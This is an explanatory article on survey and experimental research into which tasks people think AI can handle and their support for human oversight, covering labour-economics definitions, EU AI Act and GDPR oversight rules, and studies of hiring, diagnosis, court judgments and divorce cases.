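# Public beliefs that AI cannot handle non-routine tasks, and public support for human oversight

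## What counts as routine work, and what human oversight means

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) varies with the task. Many people accept AI for work that they see as data-heavy or bound by rules, such as forecasting the weather, but want a person in charge when a case seems to need judgment, feeling or attention to the individual. This preference reflects a belief that AI cannot handle non-routine tasks. The belief is accompanied by support for human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person can review, change, stop or overrule what an AI system does. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers in human–computer interaction study both, but the term "routine" comes from labour economics and "human oversight" from engineering and law.

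### Routine and non-routine tasks

The standard account of routine work comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), an economics paper on how computers had changed jobs. It divides work into tasks and counts a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A clerk who records payments is doing routine work, because someone could write out the whole procedure in advance, including the exceptions. Medical diagnosis is non-routine, because nobody has managed to write down everything that a good doctor notices and weighs.

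In this sense, whether a task is "routine" depends on whether programmers can reduce it to rules, and has little to do with how often people do it or how easy they find it. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, yet Autor and colleagues class both as non-routine because no programmer of the time could write rules for the seeing and steering involved. Long division is routine, though most people find it harder than recognising a friend.

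The economists then separated mental from physical work and predicted what cheap computers would do to each combination.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, a bank teller's repeated transactions. Prediction: computers replace workers. | Diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Prediction: computers make workers more productive. |
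| Physical work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: machines replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Prediction: little effect either way. |

American data from 1960 to 1998 largely fit the predictions for mental work. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, non-routine work with people rose to 62.2 by 1998 and routine mental work fell to 44.4. These shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

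Autor and colleagues explained the divide using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi wrote that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* gives the everyday examples of telling a joke, riding a bicycle and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. A child learns to ride by trial and error, without needing physics. Before machine learning, a programmer who wanted a robot to ride had to specify every step, branch and exception in advance, but could not do so because the programmer did not know them. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox.

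Polanyi's paradox held machines back only while they needed explicit instructions. The 2003 paper said that non-routine mental tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and it mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology still under development. Current AI systems learn from examples. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", and they illustrate the change with medical diagnosis. An older program that distinguished diseases by ten variables could become more precise about those ten but would never discover that an eleventh mattered. A system that learns from data can find the eleventh, but it usually cannot explain what it has learned, so the paradox now applies to machines as well.

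"Non-routine" therefore still describes tasks for which nobody can write the rules, but computers can now do some of them. A person who believed in 2003 that software would fail at such tasks was mostly right. The economists' definition cannot settle whether the same belief is right about the AI of late 2026.

Few people outside economics sort tasks by whether someone could write down the rules for doing them, and few studies ask them to. Researchers instead ask whether a task is "mechanical" or needs "human" skills, whether it has objective answers, how complicated it is, or whether it needs a human touch. These categories only partly match the economists' one. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) had 397 people compare machines with humans on 13 tasks. On average, participants rated machines better at identifying faces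 and slightly better at assessing danger on the road, though both tasks closely resemble textbook examples of non-routine work. Findings about "mechanical" or "objective" tasks are therefore only approximate evidence of public beliefs about non-routine work.

### Forms of human oversight

Forms of human oversight differ a good deal in how much a person sees. Suppose a city uses an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit.

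In the most demanding arrangement, a caseworker must approve each decision before the applicant gets an answer. The AI system makes a recommendation, but the caseworker reads the file and has the final say. Engineers call this a human "in the loop". It requires a person's time on every file.

The city could instead let the system decide by itself while an official monitors its decisions and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop". The official never opens most files, so they can catch a problem only if it shows up in what they monitor.

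Under an appeals arrangement, a person reviews a decision only if the applicant objects to it. This concentrates human effort on contested cases, but it leaves out applicants who do not realise that the system made a mistake or who lack the energy to challenge it.

A right to a human is a legal entitlement to deal with a person instead of an AI system. It gives that choice to the applicant, who does not first have to show that the system got anything wrong.

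Finally, someone may have the power to shut the whole system down. This power is meant for a system that is failing in general, so it doesn't help a family when a system that otherwise works well makes a mistake about their unusual circumstances.

A city could adopt several of these forms of oversight at once, as many organisations do. The differences matter when interpreting opinion polls, because a respondent who agrees that "humans should oversee AI" may have any of them in mind.

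### Two European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act concerns systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

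A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers need the competence, training and authority to do the job. Outside the biometric case, Article 14 requires developers to make intervention possible but does not require anyone to approve each decision.

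These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

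Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. Because the right covers only solely automated decisions, it does not apply if an employee really weighs the system's output before deciding.

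The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a wider package of changes to digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a later draft by member states dropped this proposal. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), member states postponed a vote on the package planned for 29 June 2026 because they disagreed about its content, so the GDPR changes had still not been adopted at the start of July.

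### How researchers measure opinion

To learn what share of a country wants human oversight, researchers need a sample that resembles the country. In a probability sample, they select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center recruits its American panel this way and has asked more than 5,000 adults at a time about AI. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for money. It is quicker and far cheaper, but these people may be younger, use the internet more or be more at ease with technology than the general population, and statistical weighting corrects this only in part.

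A poll's wording matters as much as its sample. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and would not use "AI recognises patterns in data", because she imagines a retired aunt asking what data is. Pew also often offers a "not sure" option, which can change the results considerably. When asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, 43% of US adults chose harm, 24% chose benefit, and a third were not sure. Without that option, many of the unsure would have given an opinion they did not hold.

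Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Their review, which draws mostly on North American and European surveys, also notes a shortage of good tracking studies, which ask the public the same questions year after year. Without such studies, an apparent change in attitudes may come from a change in the questionnaire.

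Surveys of this kind describe opinion but are poor at explaining it, so researchers also use vignette experiments, in which people judge randomly varied versions of a short scenario. In the second study by Langer and colleagues, 622 people read about a decision concerning an employee named Chris. The decision was either which piece of machinery Chris should maintain or how to evaluate Chris's performance. Either a manager or a system acting without human intervention made the decision. Each participant read one version and rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it. Because the versions were assigned at random, a sizeable difference between the groups must come from the scenario. This is also true in an opt-in sample, though the size of the effect may differ in the wider population.

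A vignette describes someone else's situation in a few sentences, and what people report can differ from what they do. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that "trust" in this literature may mean a judgment that a system is reliable, a stated willingness to rely on it, or the act of relying on it. They cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their own judgments about as much after advice from either. In other studies, people say they trust a system but then do not use it.

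### Why the label matters

Many vignettes tell participants almost nothing about the machine except its name, so participants must infer the rest from it. Langer and colleagues tested how much the name affects people's impressions. In their first study, each participant answered questions about one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed. Participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more complex and more human-like than "algorithm".

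The name used for the machine also affected how fair participants thought the evaluation was. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of evaluating Chris's performance at 5.80 when a manager did it, 4.05 when a "sophisticated statistical model" did it, 3.74 for an "algorithm" and 3.00 for "artificial intelligence". The manager was rated fairer than the machine under every name, but the size of the gap varied by about one point. These figures are rough because only 40 to 48 people read each version.

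For assigning maintenance work, participants trusted a "computer program" or a "robot" about as much as a human manager, but trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" less. An earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, whose scenarios Langer and colleagues reused, had found no significant gap in trust for this kind of task. A repeat of Lee's study could therefore have confirmed or contradicted it depending on the label used. But Lee also used "algorithm", which did produce a gap in the later study, so labels cannot explain the whole discrepancy.

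The choice among the ten terms made no detectable difference when participants compared the system directly with a human on the 13 tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that an explicit comparison leads people to treat every term as "not a human". If so, questions that ask people to choose between a person and a machine are safer to compare across studies than questions that ask them to rate a machine by itself. All this work predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and what people picture when they read "AI" has very probably changed since.

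## Which tasks people assign to AI and which to humans

Early experiments on trust in algorithms gave conflicting results. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises one in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake preferred a human's forecasts of how business-school applicants would perform, even when those forecasts were worse. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgment to that of an algorithm that does as well or better. In other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than humans. Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) suggested that the difference might lie in the tasks. People may see screening luggage or predicting share prices as work for a machine, but predicting how well a student will do at college as work for a person.

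### Four decisions by a manager or an algorithm

Lee distinguished tasks that need "mechanical" skills, such as processing numbers, from tasks that need "human" skills, such as subjective judgment and understanding emotion. This distinction draws on psychological research into tacit knowledge, the know-how behind Polanyi's paradox, so it is closer than most to the economists' distinction between routine and non-routine work.

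In September 2016 Lee recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, and kept 228 of them after removing those who failed attention checks or rushed. Each participant read about one of four decisions. In one, a factory worker was assigned to check a machine part based on records of past breakdowns. In another, a coffee shop worker was called in to work that afternoon because customer numbers were rising. The other two concerned a person who had applied for an engineering job along with thousands of others, and a call centre worker whose performance was under review from recordings of past calls. Some participants read that a manager had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had made it without human intervention.

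In a pilot test, 21 people thought, as Lee expected, that algorithms would do the factory and coffee-shop jobs slightly better than managers, and that managers would do the hiring and evaluation better. In the main experiment, participants rated the fairness of the decision and their trust in the decision-maker on scales from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
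|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating performance | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences between ratings of managers and algorithms were small enough to be due to chance for factory work and shifts, but very large for hiring and evaluation. Lee had predicted that people would find algorithms fairer than managers at hiring and evaluation, because these tasks leave managers the most room for favouritism. Instead, people rated algorithms as less fair.

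Participants also wrote down their reasons. Those who found a manager's decision fair mostly reasoned that choosing and evaluating staff is a manager's job, so the manager is presumably qualified to do it. Those who found an algorithm's decision fair cited its efficiency and lack of bias. A small minority hoped that a carefully designed algorithm could remove racial or gender prejudice from hiring.

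Most participants who read about an algorithm choosing applicants doubted that it could recognise a good one. They expected it to search for keywords and miss anything hard to quantify, such as personality. "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases," one wrote. In the call centre case, participants doubted that a computer could interpret tone of voice or make allowance for a couple of bad days. Others objected to an algorithm making the decision at all, including one who thought Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine". This objection is separate from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, but both would lower the same ratings.

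Doubts of this kind appeared even in the coffee shop scenario. Participants rated both the manager and the algorithm poorly because of the short notice, but some added that an algorithm would not know how far Riley had to travel or what plans he had already made. So people can see shift scheduling as mostly mechanical and still expect a machine to overlook a worker's circumstances. In the factory scenario, participants who mostly trusted the algorithm mentioned possible glitches as a reason not to trust it fully, but nobody mentioned that the manager might make a mistake.

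The results for mechanical tasks are less certain than those for human tasks. The story had eight versions, each with fewer than 30 readers on average, and a study can easily miss a moderate gap between groups that small. Langer and colleagues did find a gap in trust when they reused the factory scenario. Lee also reports an earlier laboratory study with Baykal in which people divided up a real task and found an algorithm's division less fair than one made by people, although dividing up work sounds as mechanical as assigning it.

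In Lee's four scenarios, hiring and evaluation call for human skills, but they also involve judging a person, which assigning a machine part does not. Either feature could have produced the large gaps, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Lee did not expect the boundary between mechanical and human tasks to stay where it was in 2016. Speech recognition, for example, had once seemed possible only for people. If algorithms became good at assessing applicants, people might stop minding whether a person or an algorithm did it, or they might come to see assessment as mechanical work and respect it less.

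### Objective and subjective tasks

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants in all. It proposes sorting tasks by perceived objectivity, meaning how far people think a task has answers that can be checked against facts rather than taste or opinion. People saw analysing data and giving directions as very objective, and considered algorithms better than expert humans at both. They saw hiring employees and recommending romantic partners as subjective, and considered expert humans better at those tasks.

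To test whether this preference affects behaviour, Castelo and colleagues placed four advertisements on Facebook, offering either financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. The advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm had a click rate of 0.5%, while the other three had rates between 1.6% and 2.1%. People clicked on the algorithm's financial advice about as often as the human's.

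The people who clicked did not know they were in an experiment, so politeness or a wish to seem consistent cannot explain their clicks. The clicks are still weak evidence about objectivity, because money and love differ in many other ways, including how used people are to seeing computers involved. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed.

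Another advertisement addressed part of this problem by keeping the task the same. Castelo and colleagues again offered dating advice from an algorithm, but in one version they added that, according to research, objective and quantifiable data are the best guide to choosing a partner. Boston University reports that this version attracted more clicks than the neutral one. Castelo and colleagues conclude that marketers can make people more willing to use an algorithm for a task by making the task seem more objective. However, the added sentence also told readers that the method works, and a claim like that might increase clicks for almost any product.

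The most informative experiment, by Castelo and colleagues, used a single task, predicting the future value of a stock index. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The researchers also varied whether participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

People who had not read about algorithms' ability to handle emotion and intuition relied on the algorithm less when the task description led them to think that feelings drove share prices. Their score on the study's measure of reliance was 0.22, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 in the other three groups. Among people who had read about these abilities, it made no real difference whether the task seemed objective or subjective.

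This result suggests that people had doubted whether the algorithm could do subjective tasks. If they simply disliked involving a machine in anything subjective, reading about its artistic and emotional abilities should not have helped as much as it did. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) likewise describes a belief that algorithms are ineffective at subjective tasks as the main reason for the effect that Castelo and colleagues found. In statistical terms, this belief is a mediator, an intermediate step through which one thing affects another.

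The belief is hard to change with evidence alone. Castelo and colleagues found that showing people an algorithm's superior record was less convincing when the task seemed subjective. This makes some sense, since it is unclear what would count as a superior record at recommending romantic partners.

They also found that people relied on algorithms more for tasks where they had already used them, such as getting directions from a phone, and less when a mistake would have serious consequences. Objectivity was therefore one of at least three relevant features of a task. Because these features often occur together, comparing two or four tasks cannot show how much each one matters.

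### Seventeen tasks in Switzerland

Michel and Siegrist, of ETH Zurich, compared many more tasks. They borrowed a method from risk research, in which people rate a long list of hazards on several qualities and researchers look for patterns across the list. In March 2025, a commercial survey company recruited adults aged 20 to 69 in German-speaking Switzerland, with quotas for age and gender. Michel and Siegrist had answers from 923 people after removing those who failed an attention check.

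Every participant rated the same 17 tasks three times, on sliders from 0 to 100. They first rated how subjective or objective each task was. After reading a short definition of AI, they rated how much a human or an AI should be involved, from "100% human" to "100% AI". Finally, they rated how high the risks would be if something went wrong. The table gives the average ratings for 12 of the tasks and the percentage of people who wanted no AI involvement.

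| Task | Preferred AI share | Objectivity | Risk if errors occur | Want no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 | 2% |
| Forecasting the weather | 62 | 63 | 41 | 4% |
| Programming software | 62 | 62 | 52 | 4% |
| Grading a school maths exam | 49 | 69 | 42 | 10% |
| Determining creditworthiness | 41 | 62 | 56 | 11% |
| Grading a school essay | 33 | 51 | 44 | 14% |
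| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 | 17% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 | 13% |
| Writing a novel | 29 | 34 | 28 | 17% |
| Driving a car | 28 | 60 | 71 | 21% |
| Selecting a job candidate | 26 | 52 | 53 | 18% |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 | 24% |

On average, people wanted AI to do more than half of the work in only three of the 17 tasks. But few rejected AI outright. Even for court judgments, about three in four moved the slider at least slightly towards AI. Opinions varied widely, and for most tasks, answers were typically about 25 points from the average.

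The 22% share is hard to interpret because Michel and Siegrist did not explain how the AI would take part, which they acknowledge may have affected the answers. One person may have imagined a judge using AI to look up precedents, and another a court that leaves parking fines to AI.

People rated weather forecasts and court judgments equally objective, at 63, but their preferred share of AI was 62 for forecasts and 22 for judgments. Objectivity alone can't explain that gap. The obvious difference is the risk from errors, which people rated at 41 for forecasts and 71 for judgments.

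Michel and Siegrist used a regression to estimate how the preferred AI share changes with each rating while the other stays the same. Tasks rated ten points more objective had an AI share about 11 points higher, and tasks rated ten points riskier had one nearly 7 points lower. Together, the two ratings accounted for half of the variation between tasks.

Two errors in the published paper could mislead anyone who quotes it. In the abstract, Michel and Siegrist write that people preferred more AI for more subjective tasks, but their tables and conclusion show the reverse. They also print the coefficient for risk as −0.07, which is outside its 95% confidence interval of −1.09 to −0.22. Repeating the regression with the 17 published averages gives −0.66, in the middle of the interval.

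Objectivity and risk each appear only weakly related to the preferred AI share when examined separately. Across the 17 tasks, the correlation is 0.36 for objectivity and −0.30 for risk, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. These correlations are weak because people tend to see the more objective tasks as riskier too. Medical diagnosis, for example, is rated high on objectivity, which favours AI, but also high on risk, which favours a human.

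The evidence for an effect of risk is stronger than the evidence for an effect of objectivity. Only two tasks, composing a song and writing a novel, were rated as more subjective than objective. Without them, the estimated effect of objectivity falls by more than a quarter, and the remaining 15 tasks are too few to distinguish it from zero. The effect of risk hardly changes. Michel and Siegrist recommend including more subjective tasks in future studies, such as suggesting how to decorate a living room.

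Risk also leaves much of the variation between tasks unexplained. The 30-point difference in risk between forecasts and court judgments predicts a difference of about 20 points in the AI share, half the actual gap. The same regression overestimates how much AI people want in several tasks, most of all court judgments (by 13 points), grading a maths exam (11), selecting a job candidate (9) and grading an essay (7). All four involve judging a person or their work, as did the hiring and evaluation scenarios that produced Lee's large gaps.

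This pattern may be a coincidence, since it comes from looking through 17 tasks after the fact. Determining creditworthiness also involves judging a person, but its overestimate is under 3 points. Still, the result for the maths exam is hard to explain otherwise. People rated grading the exam as the most objective of the 17 tasks and thought errors would matter little, yet they wanted a human to do about half of it.

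The maths exam also shows how differently the public and economists sort tasks. A teacher can write the marking scheme in advance, so grading the exam is close to routine. Programming is non-routine by the same definition, because nobody can list in advance all the steps for writing a program that does not yet exist. Yet people wanted AI to do 62% of the programming and 49% of the grading. Michel and Siegrist note that the tasks at the top of the list involve large amounts of data and are normally done on a computer. The Swiss participants may have judged tasks by whether they look like computer work rather than by whether they follow rules.

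Preferences varied between people as well as between tasks. People who wanted more AI in medicine also tended to want more of it in finance, driving and the courts. Attitudes to AI-written songs and novels formed a separate group, so someone who would welcome a diagnosis from AI might have no interest in reading a novel written by it.

Michel and Siegrist tested whether several kinds of trust explained these differences. People wanted more AI if they agreed with statements such as "AI is trustworthy" and "AI can assess the consequences of its actions". Believing that AI could intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice made no significant difference. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people decide based on AI's competence and pay less attention to bad intentions. However, they measured fear of bad intentions with only two statements, and their data are correlational, so the direction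 of cause and effect is uncertain.

More general attitudes had small, indirect effects. People who trusted AI companies and regulators tended to trust AI more, and so accepted more of it. People who trusted strangers tended to trust AI slightly less. Together, all these attitudes explained 25% of the variation in how much AI people wanted for the 14 objective tasks in this analysis, but only 6% for songs and novels. Attitudes may matter less for songs because listeners can judge a song themselves and stop if they dislike it, while few patients can check a diagnosis.

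### AI compared with professionals

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans whether AI or people would do a task better, whereas the Swiss survey asked who should do it. For *Views on AI* (2023), YouGov asked 2,000 adults how capable AI would be "a decade from now" compared with people who do each task professionally. Each person saw a random 15 of the 30 tasks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the question with 1,122 adults and 22 tasks, 19 of which had appeared in 2023 with the same wording. Both samples came from YouGov's opt-in panel.

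The table shows nine of the 19 repeated tasks. "Better" combines those who expected AI to be somewhat or much better than professionals, and "worse" combines those who expected it to be somewhat or much worse. The rest expected AI to be about equal or were not sure.

| Task | Better, 2023 | Better, 2025 | Worse, 2023 | Worse, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 57% | 16% | 14% |
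| Predicting weather patterns | 46% | 48% | 16% | 17% |
| Creating software | 42% | 44% | 17% | 19% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 23% | 33% | 42% |
| Choosing job candidates | 21% | 18% | 40% | 44% |
| Running a business | 21% | 17% | 38% | 47% |
| Conducting therapy | 16% | 16% | 46% | 51% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 16% | 13% | 49% | 58% |

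The ranking closely resembles the Swiss one, with weather and software near the top and hiring near the bottom. When YouGov added court cases in 2025, 54% of Americans expected AI to judge them worse than professionals would, and 17% expected it to do better. In 2023, respondents were most pessimistic about AI caring for children or elderly people, with 55% expecting it to be worse. YouGov described the tasks for which respondents favoured humans as requiring emotional intelligence, ethical judgment and creative intuition.

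Translation, at the top of the list, is another task that is not routine in the economists' sense. A translator has to interpret ambiguity, tone and idiom, and programmers never managed to write adequate rules for doing so. But many people have seen a phone translate a menu or a web page, and Castelo and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms they have already used. Familiarity is a simpler explanation for translation's high ranking than any judgment about whether translation is objective.

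In medical diagnosis, the role people want AI to have does not always match the ability they expect of it. In 2025 Americans were evenly divided on whether AI would be better or worse than doctors within a decade. The Swiss participants, surveyed a few months earlier, wanted a human to do two-thirds of the work. The two surveys differ in country, timeframe and question, so they cannot establish that people would refuse an AI they believed to be as good as a doctor. Still, the results make it risky to infer how much people want AI involved from how capable they expect it to be, or the reverse.

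Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to be worse than professionals rose for 16 of the 19 tasks asked about in both years, and the largest changes were all increases. With samples of this size, a change of less than roughly five or six points on a single task could be due to chance. The increases were larger than that for driving, running a business and ethical decisions (nine points each) and for surgery, composing music and creating visual art (seven points each). The shares for translation, weather and software barely changed, so by 2025 Americans saw a wider gap between the tasks that suit AI and those that suit people.

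Part of the rise came from fewer people being unsure. For surgery, the share who were not sure fell from 21% to 16%, while the share expecting AI to be better hardly changed. But for driving, the share expecting AI to be better fell from 30% to 23%.

In 2025 YouGov also asked about AI's current ability at ten of the tasks. It did not ask this in 2023, so the answers cannot show a trend, but they do show how much improvement people expected. Americans expected AI to improve at every task on the list. For diagnosis, 20% thought AI was already better than professionals and 43% thought it was worse, while 32% thought it would be better in a decade and 32% thought it would be worse. For therapy, 11% thought AI was already better and only 16% thought it would be better in a decade, so Americans did not expect enough progress to make it as good as a human professional.

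Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 to compare AI with people on several tasks. The share who thought AI performed worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the change was towards rating AI as about equal to people. Gallup reports that Americans still considered AI worse than people at every task included in both polls.

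Both pollsters may be right, because YouGov's comparison ends in August 2025 and concerns the distant future, while Gallup's extends into 2026 and concerns how AI performs. People could have become more impressed with current systems while losing some faith in future ones. Opinion could also have changed direction after YouGov's second poll. It is impossible to tell unless YouGov asks the same question again.

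A YouGov poll from July 2026 asked about broad types of question rather than occupations, so its results are not comparable with the earlier two. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans and 18% thought it was worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for questions that need complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. YouGov (2026) also found that frequent AI users were more likely than others to rate it above humans on all three. Using AI may have improved their opinion of it, or they may use it often because they already thought well of it.

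People's willingness to let AI do a task for them is more closely related to the consequences of a mistake than to the type of skill involved. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading their writing or searching online, but less comfortable with it diagnosing their illnesses, handling their finances, driving their taxis or doing their taxes. Preparing a tax return follows written rules about as closely as any task in these surveys, but a mistake can cost the taxpayer money.

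## What makes a case too complicated for AI in people's eyes

Whether people consider a task too complicated for AI may depend on the case. Someone might leave a divorce to AI if both partners accept the terms and need only a judge's approval, but consider it too complicated for AI if it involves an inheritance, a mortgage or a seriously ill partner.

People report less confidence in AI when a survey asks about "complex" decisions. In *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, a survey of about 335 people, 68% were somewhat or very confident in AI's ability to make simple decisions. For complex decisions, 25% were not confident and 28% were neutral. But a respondent might call a decision complex because it is hard to work out, a mistake would do serious harm, or it involves strong feelings.

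Experiments suggest that emotional content slightly lowers people's trust in AI. High stakes probably make people more reluctant to let AI make a decision. Technical difficulty alone does not seem to lower trust much, and it may even make people more willing to take AI's advice.

### One divorce in three versions

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) varied the case but not the task to separate technical from emotional complexity. They recruited 608 Americans through Mechanical Turk for one experiment and 1,214 for another. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had fallen out of love and agreed to divorce.

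In the simple version, the couple shared costs and property equally. The technically complex version added unequal shares of property, a mortgage and an inheritance, and the emotionally complex version added details such as the partner's mental health problems. The researchers meant these additions to make the case more complex without changing its legal outcome. Some participants read that an experienced local judge would decide the case, and others that a fully automated AI system would decide it by applying legislation and earlier rulings.

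Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable their judge was, and the researchers averaged the four answers into a measure of trust. Participants also said how likely they would be to submit the case to the court, and how fast and expensive they expected the judge to be.

| Average rating | Human judge, experiment 1 | AI judge, experiment 1 | Human judge, experiment 2 | AI judge, experiment 2 |
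|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–9) | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.58 | 5.65 |
| Willingness to submit the case (1–11) | 8.39 | 5.61 | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| Speed (1–9) | 5.70 | 7.24 | 5.84 | 7.12 |
| Expense (1–9) | 5.68 | 4.17 | 5.54 | 4.30 |

Participants found the technical and emotional versions equally complicated, and both more complicated than the simple one. In both experiments, only the emotional version lowered trust in the AI judge. The technical complications, a mortgage and an inheritance, made no detectable difference, which suggests that complexity alone does not make people doubt AI.

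The effect is very small, however. Partial eta squared measures its size as roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Whether the judge was human or AI accounted for 7% of the variation in trust. The interaction, meaning how much the effect of having an AI judge depended on the version of the case, accounted for about 1% in the first experiment and 0.5% in the second. It accounted for 0.3% when Yalcin and colleagues pooled all three of their studies, which had 3,039 participants in total. The published statistics imply that emotional details lowered trust in the AI judge by roughly half a point on the nine-point scale, while replacing the human judge with AI lowered trust by nearly a full point.

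The second experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that emotional cases are a special weakness of AI. The significance tests suggest that emotional details lowered trust in the human judge about as much as in the AI judge. The two judges differed mainly in the technical version, which lowered trust only in the human. In the first experiment, by contrast, emotional details lowered trust in the AI judge but apparently not in the human one. Technical complexity did not reduce trust in the AI judge in either experiment.

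The type of complexity mattered even less for participants' willingness to use the court. In every version, they were much more willing to submit their case to a human judge than to an AI judge, and the gap did not vary detectably between versions. They preferred the human even though they expected the AI to be faster and cheaper. An emotionally complex divorce made them somewhat less willing to go before either judge.

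Yalcin and colleagues suggest that learning an AI would decide the case affected participants' willingness to go before the judge so strongly that the details of the case had no further effect. Average willingness to go before the AI judge was close to the midpoint of the scale, and answers varied widely, so there was still room for emotional details to lower it.

The experiments also do not establish that feelings explain the fall in trust. A partner's mental illness makes a divorce more emotional, but it also raises the possible harm from a bad decision, and the experiments cannot separate the two. Participants may have thought the illness should affect the outcome, even though the researchers did not intend it to. The experiments also did not include a judge who uses AI as an aid, or vary whether the couple got a hearing, as other research on robot judges has done.

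### Disputes that people want a human to settle

Fujita and Watamura (2026) covered a much wider range of cases in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*. They gave 1,384 Japanese adults one-sentence descriptions of 46 legal disputes and asked them to choose between AI and a human for each, on a four-point scale from 1 ("definitely AI") to 4 ("definitely human") with no neutral answer. The table shows ten of the disputes.

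| Dispute | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A couple filed for divorce | 3.06 |
| Police arrested a murder suspect | 3.02 |
| Divorcing parents disagreed over custody | 3.00 |
| A drunk person caused a commotion in a park | 2.90 |
| A building collapsed, injuring or killing people | 2.80 |
| Someone trafficked large quantities of narcotics | 2.71 |
| A company broke environmental law and caused pollution | 2.61 |
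| A company leaked a customer's personal information | 2.54 |
| Someone was involved in an online scam | 2.48 |
| Motorists ran a red light and crashed | 2.46 |

Only the last two disputes fell on the AI side of the midpoint, and by a small margin. Participants still distinguished clearly between types of case. A statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together produced two groups, one mostly of disputes about formal rules, such as patents, contracts and food safety (average rating 2.65), and one mostly of family conflict and violence (2.89). The difference is fairly large relative to how much individuals' answers varied.

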